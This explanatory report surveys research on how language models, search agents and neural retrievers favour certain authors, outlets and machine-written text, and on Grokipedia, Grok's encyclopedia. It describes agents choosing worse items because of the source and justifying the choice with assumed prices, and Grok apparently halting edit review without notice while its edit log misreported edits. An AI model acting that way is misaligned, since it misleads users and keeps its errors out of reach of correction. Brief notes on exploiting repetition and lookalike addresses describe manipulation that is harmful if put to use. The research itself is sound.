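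Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, found no significant bias by gender, race or country in the scholars that language models recommended. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 to name 50 important scholars in each of four areas of artificial intelligence, then compared the answers with lists of 50 they had compiled from citation counts and expert judgement. Men made up most of both the models' lists and the comparison lists.

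The two results are compatible, partly because the studies used different benchmarks and tasks. The study by He compared the same work under two names, so its standard was equal treatment. Tian and colleagues compared the models with the existing scholarly elite, so a model that copied decades of unequal recognition would pass. The models in the study by He chose from a list they were given, while those tested by Tian and colleagues had to recall names from training.

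Sample size matters even more. Suppose a comparison list is 85% male. An advantage for men as large as GPT-4o's in He's experiment would raise their share to 86%, but with two lists of 50, the shares would have to differ by about 14 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The null result therefore rules out a gross distortion in these four areas but is only weak evidence against a bias of the size He measured. The study's other data were also weak. In a related task, only 15% of the papers GPT-4o recommended and 20% of those Claude recommended counted as correct. The software that guessed scholars' race from their names also gave inconsistent results.

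Fame complicates any such comparison because models know more about people who appear often in their training data. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, therefore matched authors from different groups by the number of Google results for their names. They gave 11 models thousands of quotations and asked who had written them. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right author only about a quarter of the time, but their accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher for white men than for white women, Black men or Black women. Google results are a rough measure of fame, and equally famous people may not be quoted equally often, so some of this gap may still come from how often each quotation appears in the training data.

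A researcher's standing may matter more than gender. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) had models review papers and varied the authors' affiliation, gender, seniority and publication history. They found a consistently strong bias by affiliation.

### Taking the names away

If an author's name changes the model's judgement, the obvious remedy is to remove the name, which works better than telling the model to ignore it. He told the model not to guess gender or favour the majority. This reduced the bias only slightly, and it strengthened the preference for the majority when most authors were women.

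Blind evaluation has to cover every text, because a missing name may not be neutral when other texts have one. Popov found that files with a person's name tended to score higher than files with none, so a journal that let authors choose anonymity could disadvantage those who chose it. Three of the four models in Germani and Spitale's experiment instead gave their highest ratings to unattributed statements.

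Hiding the author's name also can't remove clues in the text itself. An applicant who writes in African American English would still face the large penalty for dialect. If that applicant has a Black-associated name, hiding it would also take away the small advantage in hireability. The two effects come from separate experiments, so they can't simply be added, but hiding names could leave some people slightly worse off.

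An author's name can also be useful. A model that compares claims about a drug should know whether the manufacturer wrote one of them, and a first-hand account of caste discrimination depends on who gives it. He notes that author details are often important for choosing references. These details also help a system give credit. When Berman and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to describe the context of a quotation without asking for the author, it named nobody for 47% of quotations by white men and 64% of those by Black women. When the input included the right author, it failed to name that person in only about 4% of cases for both groups. With Llama 4 Maverick, a 10-point gap between the groups remained.

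A search system could avoid much of this loss by removing authors' names before it ranks documents and restoring the names before it writes the answer. The names would then be available for crediting authors and for checking whether the ranking had left out a group. None of these experiments tested this approach, and it wouldn't help when the author's identity is part of the evidence.

Where names have to stay, the blind condition can still serve as a test. A press release on Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, advises users to ask the same question with and without the source and to treat a changed answer as a warning. One pair of answers is not enough, because when Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeatedly marked the same file under the same name, its marks commonly varied by half a point either way, ten times the average gap between the marks for "Sergey" and "Chen".

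## Which outlets and websites a model trusts

When an assistant searches the web, each result has a web address and usually an outlet's name, and the model may have learned that outlet's reputation from its training data. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested whether 12 models from six developers preferred some news outlets, academic journals and online shops over others.

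In the direct test, a model saw only the names of two outlets and ranked them by journalistic standards. In the indirect test, it took the role of a news editor and chose which of two short articles to publish. The articles covered the same event with equivalent content, and the researchers varied the outlets named on them. Each outlet received a score:

preference percentage = comparisons the outlet won ÷ all comparisons that included it

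If a model judged only the articles, every outlet would score about 50%. In the direct test on outlets of different political leanings, GPT-4.1-Mini's scores had a standard deviation of 29 points, roughly what a strict ranking would produce if the higher-ranked outlet won every time. In the indirect test, it was 18 points, so having articles to read weakened the preference but left much of it. The match between the two tests' rankings varied widely across models, so asking a model which outlets it trusts is a poor way to predict which ones it will use.

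Models with strong preferences largely agreed on the ranking, which Khan and colleagues tentatively attribute to shared web data. Tuning also matters, since two of the models were built on the same base version of Llama 3.1 but had standard deviations of 19 and 4 points in the indirect test.

The researchers also looked for an explanation of the rankings in ten public training corpora, where they counted documents containing both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had a high count but a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high rankings. The number of such documents therefore doesn't explain the rankings, but their content still might, because the count didn't separate praise of an outlet's standards from attacks on them.

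### Sensible and less sensible preferences

Some of these preferences sensibly match the source to the topic. When models chose papers for a university seminar, they picked the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the topic was medicine and 19% of the time if it was computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. There were exceptions. For papers about computational linguistics, models ranked a physics and mathematics journal above a specialist workshop on machine translation.

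Khan and colleagues then replaced the names with credentials. The models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of recent citations. Some models favoured outlets with more followers, while others favoured those with fewer. GPT-4.1-Mini favoured outlets with fewer followers in the direct test and those with more in the indirect test.

Models usually ranked outlets similarly when given a web address or social media handle instead of a name, provided the address resembled the name. GPT-4.1-Nano chose "Associated Press Fact Check" 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time as "@apfactcheck". Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this with an address that looks like a trusted brand. A genuine outlet can also lose the benefit of its reputation if its address is an unfamiliar abbreviation.

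### Real news and a failed instruction

The researchers ran a more realistic test using AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to choose one of three articles. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and showing the outlets' names strengthened this preference. When the researchers swapped the names, models chose right-leaning articles more often if they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Some of the apparent political preference for certain content is therefore a preference for certain outlets.

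*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared three models' ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites, and found that the models tended to misclassify right-leaning outlets as unreliable. Lower reliability therefore does not fully justify the models' lower ratings of these outlets.

Khan and colleagues also told the models not to be swayed by preconceived notions about news sources. This did little to reduce the bias and sometimes increased it. Instructions worked better when they specified what to look for. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price.

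### When sources contradict each other

Models may already associate real outlets with particular reputations, which makes it hard to tell whether a model trusts newspapers in general or the BBC in particular. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this problem by inventing both the facts and the sources. They gave 13 models two tables about a fictional person, place or organisation. The tables differed in one detail, such as nationality, and the model had to choose between the two answers. One table might be attributed to the civil registry of an invented town and the other to "@GrantedMortal7505". Like Germani and Spitale, the researchers measured the effect of the source labels by comparing results with and without them, in this case the probability of an answer.

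Across 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts, the models overall preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. All the models favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. The preference for more followers was more consistent than in Khan and colleagues' results. Most models also slightly favoured newspapers from the same place as the subject, which should help local outlets.

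Models that otherwise favoured the government's table over a social media user's switched to the user's version when it appeared twice and the government's once, even though the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. The repetition shifted the average preference by 30 points, or by 34 when the two copies were attributed to different users. But when the researchers named both users above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government. The models were responding mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people who supported the claim.

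Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%, while the model kept at least 72.5% of its original source preferences.

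The experiment used only English, and the models answered without reasoning first. It also used identical tables, whereas websites usually reword what they copy. If the effect extends to ordinary search results, a national news agency's report reprinted on five sites could outweigh a local newspaper's account that appears on one. A small group could also exploit the effect by posting the same false claim many times.

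### Agents that search for themselves

Song, Park and colleagues (2026) moved from prepared pairs to real web searches in *Source Preference in the Wild*. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as agents handling 4,822 requests to find products, hotels and academic papers. An agent saw up to ten results at a time, each with a title, a short excerpt and a web address. Another model, which could not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each item met.

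The researchers compared items that met the same requirements and rotated each list so every item appeared in every position. They calculated how much more or less often an agent would choose a source's items than an average source's. All 12 models preferred some sources and avoided others, and they largely agreed on which. For example, all 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

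Song and colleagues next paired items where one met every requirement that the other did, plus one more:

inversion rate = cases where the agent chose only the worse item ÷ cases where it chose exactly one of the two

When the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from a source the agent tended to avoid, the median inversion rate (how often agents chose the worse item) was 68%. When the sources were swapped, it was 2%. When both sources were neutral, it was 19%, which gives an idea of how often agents choose the worse item for reasons other than source preference.

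These figures don't prove that the source's name caused the choice. The researchers had classified the sources using the same runs, so a hotel website with better descriptions could have been labelled "preferred" and won these comparisons because of them. Hiding names and addresses reduced the preference for favoured sources by an average of only 5.8 points, and the bias against the others by 5.9. Among the twelve most common sources, the median preferences were about 15 points for and 18 points against, so much of the effect probably came from other differences between the items.

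The relabelling test is better evidence that the source itself affects a model's choice. Song and colleagues swapped the sources of two items that met the same requirements, leaving the titles and text unchanged. In all 12 models and all three types of search, an item did better under the preferred source. The advantage ranged from 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 9 to 21 for academic papers and 3 to 24 for hotels, although three of the hotel results were not statistically significant.

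### How a source becomes a shortcut

Song and colleagues propose two causes. In the first, a model learns during training that a source tends to offer better items, then favours that source even when its item is no better. To test this, they invented pairs of shops and trained three small models on 5,000 choices between products. The correct choice always depended on the product, but in one version of the training data it came from a particular shop 80% of the time. Models trained on that version chose the shop's product in 70% to 75% of cases where both products were equally good. When the shop had supplied the better product only 20% of the time, the models chose its product in 25% to 28% of such cases.

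In effect, the models had learned a stereotype about the shop, although no one had rewarded them for favouring it. In the same experiment, training on data in which each shop supplied the better product half the time almost completely removed an existing preference for Amazon, which suggests a remedy. This would be much harder to do for the open web, because a developer would have to balance thousands of sources, many of which really do differ in quality.

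The second proposed cause is missing information. When a product's description omitted the price, agents sometimes justified choosing a preferred shop by reasoning that it was usually cheap. The researchers tried three changes: listing the same price for both products, telling the agent that the web address had nothing to do with price, and telling it that the less favoured shop was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred shop's product with no change and with each of the three.

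| Model | No change | Same price added | Told address is irrelevant | Told other shop is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |

Adding the price weakened every model's preference, but Qwen3.5 still chose the preferred shop about 94% of the time, so the missing price explains little of its preference. Telling the agent to disregard the address had almost no effect, and a similar instruction had also failed with the AllSides articles. Telling it that the other shop was cheap had a larger effect, but this replaces one assumption with another that may be false, and it requires knowing in advance which shop the model disfavours. The agents couldn't open the pages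 they found, and an agent that could check the price might rely less on reputation.

### The case for trusting established sources

A reader with no time to check a claim is usually right to believe a civil registry over an anonymous account. Models also judge many sources well. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* reports that their ratings matched those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that assesses news outlets, for more than 90% of websites with high or low credibility. Caution about unknown websites has become more important as the amount of generated text on the web grows. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that about 16% of the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited in answers on politics, health and the environment were AI-generated.

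A sensible preference for one source can still shut another out completely. Suppose that a large newspaper gets 90% of disputed facts right and an unknown local site gets 60% right, with independent errors. The newspaper alone is right in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of cases, and the local site alone is right in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. When only one is right, it is therefore the newspaper six times out of seven, so a model that must pick one answer should pick the newspaper's. But if the model always does so, users never see the local site's version, even the one time in seven when it is correct. A model could avoid this by reporting the disagreement, but most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested seldom chose "can't be answered" when they had that option.

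An outlet's average accuracy may also be a poor guide to whether a particular story is accurate. A national newspaper that is more accurate overall may rely on a police statement about a raid in a minority neighbourhood, while a community newspaper has spoken to the residents. Schuster and colleagues note that institutions tend to reproduce a society's inequalities, and that when they do, marginalised individuals can be more credible than the institutional account.

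Popularity is also an imperfect guide to credibility. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), non-experts rated about 95% of mainstream news outlets as trustworthy, while journalists judged 30% of them not credible. A model that learned from ordinary people's opinions of famous outlets could overestimate their credibility too.

### Small, local and minority-language outlets

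A model may also treat an unfamiliar source as an unreliable one, which can disadvantage a community whose accounts appear mainly in small outlets. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) found that models classified popular and American outlets more accurately than obscure, new or foreign ones. In an example from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), Llama 3.3 gave a website a low rating because it could find no information about the site. Human raters also considered it unreliable, but the same reasoning would count against an honest newspaper that few people have written about. Developers can also build in this rule deliberately, as in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, where the instructions allowed the model to conclude that a source had low credibility if there was "virtually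 no information" about it.

The closest direct test compared how often search engines and AI systems return domestic news outlets. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked three search engines and four AI systems about 1,901 news events in nine countries. For users searching from their own country in its main language, 41.3% of the news outlets that the search engines returned were domestic. The AI systems' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. Results for tourists and users abroad were mixed, and in Peru and El Salvador GPT-4o mini returned a larger domestic share than Google. The systems date from 2024 and 2025. The study also can't separate the model's effect on which outlets appear from that of the search tool that supplied its results.

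The University of Sydney's *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 434 news summaries that Microsoft's Copilot wrote for an Australian user. Only about a fifth linked to Australian media, mostly to a few dominant outlets. But the prompts asked for things like the top global news stories, for which foreign sources are reasonable, and the research dates from 2024, according to Birmingham (2026), in *AI platforms favour global media over Australian outlets, Sydney Uni study finds*.

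More recent evidence shows that AI citations favour outlets that are already large. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) found that citations by AI systems were between 1.23 and 2.08 times as concentrated as visits to news websites. It measured concentration by adding up the squares of outlets' percentage shares. For example, four outlets with 25% each give 2,500, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 5,200, or 2.08 times as much. AI systems also tended to favour a country's state-controlled media when the prompt was in that country's language. Those outlets may be the least likely to carry the side of a minority in conflict with its government.

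Language can put an outlet at a disadvantage even after a search has found it. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) gave models translated versions of the same documents and found that all of them favoured the English versions when citing evidence. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026) gave models, including GPT-5.2, contradictory news reports in five languages. The models usually asserted one version without mentioning the conflict. They tended to favour the language of the prompt, which would help a minority-language newspaper when people ask in its language but hurt it when they ask in another.

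None of these studies compares a minority community's outlets with those of the majority in the same country. The Latin American study would count both a national newspaper in São Paulo and an Indigenous community's news site as Brazilian. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, tested models' knowledge of 2,267 Canadian news stories, all from national outlets. The harm to these communities is therefore inferred from the models' preference for large, familiar and institutional sources. Researchers could easily test for it directly with Khan and colleagues' method, by labelling the same article with the name of a Dalit or Roma news site and then with that of a national newspaper.

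## Search systems that rank machine-written text higher

An assistant chooses from documents that a search system has found, and that system can favour some texts over others even when no outlet or author is named. Older search systems match words. The best-known formula, BM25, gives a document points for each query word it contains, and more points for rare words. A search for "car insurance" can therefore miss a page that says only "motor cover".

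A neural retriever gets around this by comparing meanings. A network called an encoder turns the query into a list of numbers, often 768 of them, and does the same for every document. The system multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results:

score = (q₁ × d₁) + (q₂ × d₂) + (q₃ × d₃) + …

If the lists had only two numbers, a document at (0.7, 0.7) would score 0.98 against a query at (0.6, 0.8), and one at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96, so the first would rank higher. When two documents have the same meaning, their scores are so close that a slight difference in wording can decide the order.

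The encoder usually starts as a language model. Developers then train it on queries paired with passages that people marked as relevant, so that it scores those passages higher than others. The most common training set is MS MARCO, a large public collection of queries and passages. Many search systems also have a re-ranker, a slower model that compares the query with each of the top results and reorders them.

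### The same passage, rewritten

The question of whether search systems favour machine-written text goes back to *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages, using the prompt "Please rewrite the following text", and mixed the rewrites with the originals. In a blind check of 100 pairs, they and their colleagues judged both versions equally relevant to the query in 99 cases.

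The table shows how often each version of a correct abstract came first in 300 searches. The last column is calculated from those figures, and a system with no preference would score about 50%.

| System | Human version first | Machine version first | Machine share of correct first places |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 26.7% | 21.0% | 44% |
| Contriever (neural) | 24.0% | 31.0% | 56% |
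| TAS-B (neural) | 20.0% | 31.7% | 61% |
| ANCE (neural) | 15.3% | 24.7% | 62% |
| monoT5 (neural re-ranker) | 19.7% | 39.7% | 67% |

Dai and colleagues report these gaps as a percentage of the average of the two figures, which gives −47% for ANCE and −67% for monoT5. These percentages sound more dramatic than the equivalent machine shares of 62% and 67%. The gap narrows when more results are counted. Across ANCE's top five, it was −14%, because both versions often made the list. On the Wikipedia passages, machine-written text took 52% to 63% of correct first places, depending on which of the four neural retrievers was used. Rewrites by ChatGPT gave similar results.

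Word-matching search systems rank documents higher when they share vocabulary with the query, whether a person or a model wrote the query. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, tested four of these systems and found that they ranked human documents higher when people had written the queries, but machine documents higher when a model had rephrased them. Since AI assistants often write their own search queries, going back to word matching would not reliably stop machine text from ranking above human text.

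### Predictable text

The first detailed explanation for the neural systems' preference concerns perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. It is calculated from the same logarithmic penalty that models are trained to lower:

perplexity = e^(average penalty per word)

Perplexity measures how hard a passage is for a language model to predict. If the model gave every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly choose likely words. In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that retrievers learn to treat predictability as a sign of relevance. They show in a simplified mathematical model that changes which make a passage more predictable also raise its relevance score, because the retriever was built from a language model.

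Researchers had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different temperatures. Higher temperatures produced less predictable text, which has higher perplexity, and the retriever ANCE gave that text lower scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was below −0.8 in all three collections. However, the researchers plotted averages, which can correlate almost perfectly even when perplexity is a poor predictor of any single document's score.

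Their second test estimated how much perplexity itself changes the score, using six retrievers and three collections. The effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of the 18 combinations, and Wang and colleagues call it relatively weak. The method also assumes what it needs to prove, that perplexity explains the score gap between human and machine versions. It essentially divides that gap by the difference in their perplexity, so the effect of any other difference that raises machine text's scores is counted as an effect of perplexity too.

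### Training data can reverse the preference

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, noticed that the neural retrievers in the original study had all been trained on MS MARCO. They therefore used the same paired texts to test retrievers before and after that training. The table shows Contriever's results on the Wikipedia passages, again calculated from the published figures.

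| Contriever's training | Machine share of correct first places |
|---|---|
| Before any relevance labels | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages, human versions | 26% |
| Wikipedia passages, machine versions | 62% |

A fixed preference for predictable text can't explain these reversals, because the test passages were the same each time. Xion and Nejdl also tested perplexity directly, using each retriever's own encoder to measure which version of a passage was more predictable and then checking whether that version got the higher score. For Contriever on the scientific abstracts, it did so 42.2% of the time before MS MARCO training and 46.1% afterwards, compared with 50% expected by chance. So even when Contriever scored machine text higher, it didn't consistently score the more predictable version higher. The measurement is imperfect because it attaches a word-predicting component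 from another model to an encoder that has since changed.

The evidence that MS MARCO creates the preference is less clear than the Contriever results suggest. One retriever, E5, strongly favoured machine versions of the abstracts before it was trained on any relevance labels. The researchers also trained three retrievers on MS MARCO themselves, and at least two of these became much worse at searching. One put a correct abstract first in 46% of searches before the training and in about 10% afterwards. Preferences measured in a retriever that performs this badly may not carry over to one that works properly.

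The drop to 26% may also have a simple cause. The training and test queries drew on the same Wikipedia collection, so Contriever's training probably included the human versions of some test passages. Training on the abstracts, by contrast, shifted Contriever away from human text.

### A shortcut in the relevance labels

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, provide stronger evidence on the role of training and suggest how it works. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections and measured the shares of the top five places held by machine-written and human-written text, giving higher places more weight. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on every collection. Machine versions held about 55% of the weighted places on average for these five, ranging from just over 50% to 67%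 across combinations of retriever and collection. Other types of retriever had mixed preferences.

The researchers then trained three of the other retrievers on MS MARCO, and all three shifted towards machine text on average. Machine passages tended to be shorter than the originals, but lengthening them did not remove the preference.

One explanation traces the preference for machine text to the relevance labels people gave the training data. Passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO are more predictable than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer, more specific words. Machine text differs from human text in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to associate these traits with relevance will therefore score machine text higher, even though the labels date from before the web contained much of it.

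The numbers that the encoders assign to passages fit this account. Huang and colleagues calculated the average shift in these numbers from an irrelevant passage to a relevant one, and from a human-written passage to its machine-written version. The two shifts pointed in similar directions, far more so than random shifts would.

They also varied the irrelevant passages used in training. When these were passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, both sides of the comparison had the same polish, and the average gap between human and machine shares was 2.3 points. When they were unmarked passages that resembled the query, the gap was 10.9 points. This is the best evidence for the shortcut, but the researchers acknowledge that changing the irrelevant passages also changes how hard the training task is.

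Perplexity is one of several surface features in this account. Across 57.6 million query-document pairs, its correlation with the score was between −0.021 and −0.033, which accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation. Such a small effect could still decide the order of two otherwise equal passages, but Xion and Nejdl's paired test makes perplexity unlikely to be the main cause. Relevance training is the better explanation, and it plausibly works through surface shortcuts. It is still unclear why some human-written training sets produce the preference and others don't.

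### Correcting the ranking

Dai and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever a machine-written version scored higher than its human original. A strong enough penalty reversed the preference without making searches of human text less accurate, but this method requires retraining the retriever.

Wang and colleagues instead adjust the scores afterwards, using 128 training examples to estimate how much low perplexity raises each retriever's scores. The correction was often too large or too small. On one collection, ANCE went from −21% to +35% on the relative measure, so it ended up preferring human text more strongly than it had preferred machine text. On another, the retriever coCondenser only went from −68% to −45%. Accuracy usually fell by less than two points, but BERT lost almost eight on medical searches. Even a perfect correction would not show that perplexity caused the bias,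 since adjusting for any feature that separates the two kinds of text could have a similar effect.

Huang and colleagues reduce retrievers' preference for machine-written text by adjusting each document's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. They calculate the average shift from human to machine text and remove the part of each embedding that lies along that shift. This takes one simple calculation per document and no retraining. On five collections, between 10% and 67% of the original preference remained, depending on the retriever.

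A developer also has to decide whether to treat human and machine-written text equally. Favouring human text would help reward people for writing, but it could lower the ranking of an article that someone wrote in a second language and polished with a model.

### From ranking to stereotypes

If generated text contains more stereotypes than human text and search systems rank it higher, readers will see more stereotypes in their search results. AI assistants that search before they answer will also retrieve more of them.

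The first premise depends on the model and the stereotype. The untuned OLMo model appeared to exaggerate the male skew of its corpus, while the tuned versions mostly wrote about women. The second premise holds for many retrievers, but researchers have established it mainly with machine rewrites of existing passages. A faithful rewrite of a prejudiced passage is still prejudiced, so these experiments show that retrievers prefer machine wording, but not whether they prefer stereotyped content.

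If a search system treats stereotyped and neutral text alike, its contribution is easy to calculate:

added stereotypes = (machine share of results − machine share of collection) × (machine stereotype rate − human stereotype rate)

Suppose that half of a collection is machine-written, and that 15% of the machine pages and 10% of the human ones contain a stereotype. If a search system favored neither kind, 12.5% of its results would contain the stereotype, which is 2.5 percentage points more than if every page were human-written. If the system favored machine pages so that they made up 55% of the results, the figure would rise by another 0.25 points, to 12.75%. If machine pages contained fewer stereotypes than human ones, the same preference would reduce readers' exposure to stereotypes.

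The effect would be larger if retrievers favoured stereotyped wording, and there is some reason to suspect they do. *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?* (2020) compared BM25 with six neural systems on queries that didn't mention gender. The neural systems returned considerably more gender-biased results, and the most accurate ones were the most biased overall. The experiment predates the spread of machine-written web pages and didn't examine whether a text's authorship affects its ranking.

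*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) tested how retrieving stereotyped documents changes a model's answers. It gave 16 models questions from the BBQ bias benchmark that the accompanying text did not answer, such as which of two people was the secretary. Each model's score was the percentage of answers that followed the stereotype minus the percentage that contradicted it. GPT-3.5's gender score rose from 5.2 with no retrieved documents to 14.5 with ten documents from a stereotyped collection. The newer o4-mini's score rose from 2.1 to 9.7, and scores rose for all 16 models.

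The effect was much weaker when the text did contain the answer. Showing the models examples of fair answers helped little, but GPT-3.5's score fell to 6.4 when it first wrote a neutral summary of the documents. However, the documents were single sentences from bias tests, such as "women don't know how to drive", and ordinary search results are rarely so blunt or uniform.

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated what happens when generated answers are repeatedly added to the collection that a system searches. Five models answered each question, and their answers became documents for the next round. In the first round, machine text made up 81% of the top five results with one neural retriever, compared with 34% with BM25. After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results, and the top results had become more alike.

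Much of that decline follows from the simulation's design. Each round added five new model-written answers and no human text, so after ten rounds the new answers could fill all 50 places. The models had also written their answers for those exact questions, so some deserved to rank highly. The simulation measured accuracy and variety, but not stereotypes.

No published experiment seems to test the whole argument. Zhang and colleagues varied the stereotypes in the text but not who had written it, and Chen and colleagues varied the authorship but didn't measure stereotypes. A combined test would need text that models had written from scratch, because rewrites largely inherit the content of the original. But rewriting was meant to keep the content the same, so without it a machine-written biography could rank above a human one because of its wording, its stereotypes or a better match to the query.

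## Grokipedia: an AI-written encyclopedia that other AI systems cite

Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), writes the articles in Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. Musk launched the site on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which volunteers write and edit. Search engines and AI assistants can find Grokipedia's articles on the open web, whereas the machine-written pages in the retrieval experiments stayed inside researchers' test collections.

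Musk had called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda" and promised that Grokipedia would tell the whole truth, according to *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025). His complaint has some basis. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites research that found political bias in many Wikipedia articles on American politics, although the strength and direction of that bias changed over time. The paper also cites the argument that bias comes from Wikipedia's editors, who are mostly young, white, Western men, and from sources written by similar people. This differs somewhat from Musk's objection that Wikipedia is too left-wing, since an encyclopedia could move to the right and still contain little about women or people outside the West.

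### How Grok makes and edits articles

According to Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Musk said that programmers had told the system to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, almost the whole site, within three days of the launch. They used an encoder, like those in neural retrievers, to compare passages with the Wikipedia article of the same title, on a scale where identical passages score 1.

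About 56% of the articles carried a notice saying that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and their average similarity was 0.90. The rest averaged 0.77, still fairly close. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), a separate comparison with its own similarity scores, found an average of 0.79 for pages on the same topic and about 0.62 for mismatched pages. Some articles without the notice were also partly copied, including one on an Indian power station that kept Wikipedia's mistake, "Commissioned on 1996".

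Grok rewrote articles on some subjects much more than others. Of the articles on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93.1% lacked the notice, compared with 44% of all articles on the site. (The paper compares the 93.1% with 56%, but that is the share of articles that had the notice.) Most articles on politics, history and religion also lacked it, while most on biology, computing and sport had it.

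Readers can't edit Grokipedia directly, but they can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. By early 2026, Grok was also making most of the suggestions itself, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 pages and found that Grok had apparently stopped deciding on them around 24 April 2026. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. As a test, they submitted an uncontroversial update, that SpaceX had listed its shares in June, and it also went unanswered. They then compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the articles' text.

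The site's log of earlier edits was also unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite on 14 March, the log began to show many accepted edits as rejected, even though some of those changes were still in the articles. A reader who found a prejudiced sentence could therefore struggle to trace its source, and could not get it changed during the halt.

Activity resumed in late September 2026, according to Adair. By 1 October Grokipedia was accepting edits again and had a redesigned version 0.3, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026).

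### Weaker sources, and more of them

Triedman and Mantzarlis checked the citations in Grokipedia and Wikipedia against reliability ratings for websites, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sites rated 0.6 or higher received 21.3% of Grokipedia's citations and 27.4% of Wikipedia's. Most citations in both encyclopedias went to sites with no rating, so the remaining citations aren't all to unreliable sites. Grokipedia had almost twice as many citations as Wikipedia, so it cited highly rated sites more times in total.

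Sites rated below 0.2 had three times as large a share of the citations in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, but that was still only 0.03%, or 12,522 citations. Among them were 180 citations to three sites that the matching Wikipedia articles never cited:

- Stormfront, a white nationalist forum, had 42.
- InfoWars, a conspiracy website, had 34.
- Natural News, which promotes conspiracy theories about vaccines, accounts for the remaining 104.

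These are fewer than one in 200,000 of Grokipedia's citations, so they matter mainly because they show that the system had no effective rule against citing such sites. Citing them can be legitimate, for example in an article about Stormfront itself. But the article "Clinton body count" cited InfoWars twice as evidence, with no warning about its reliability.

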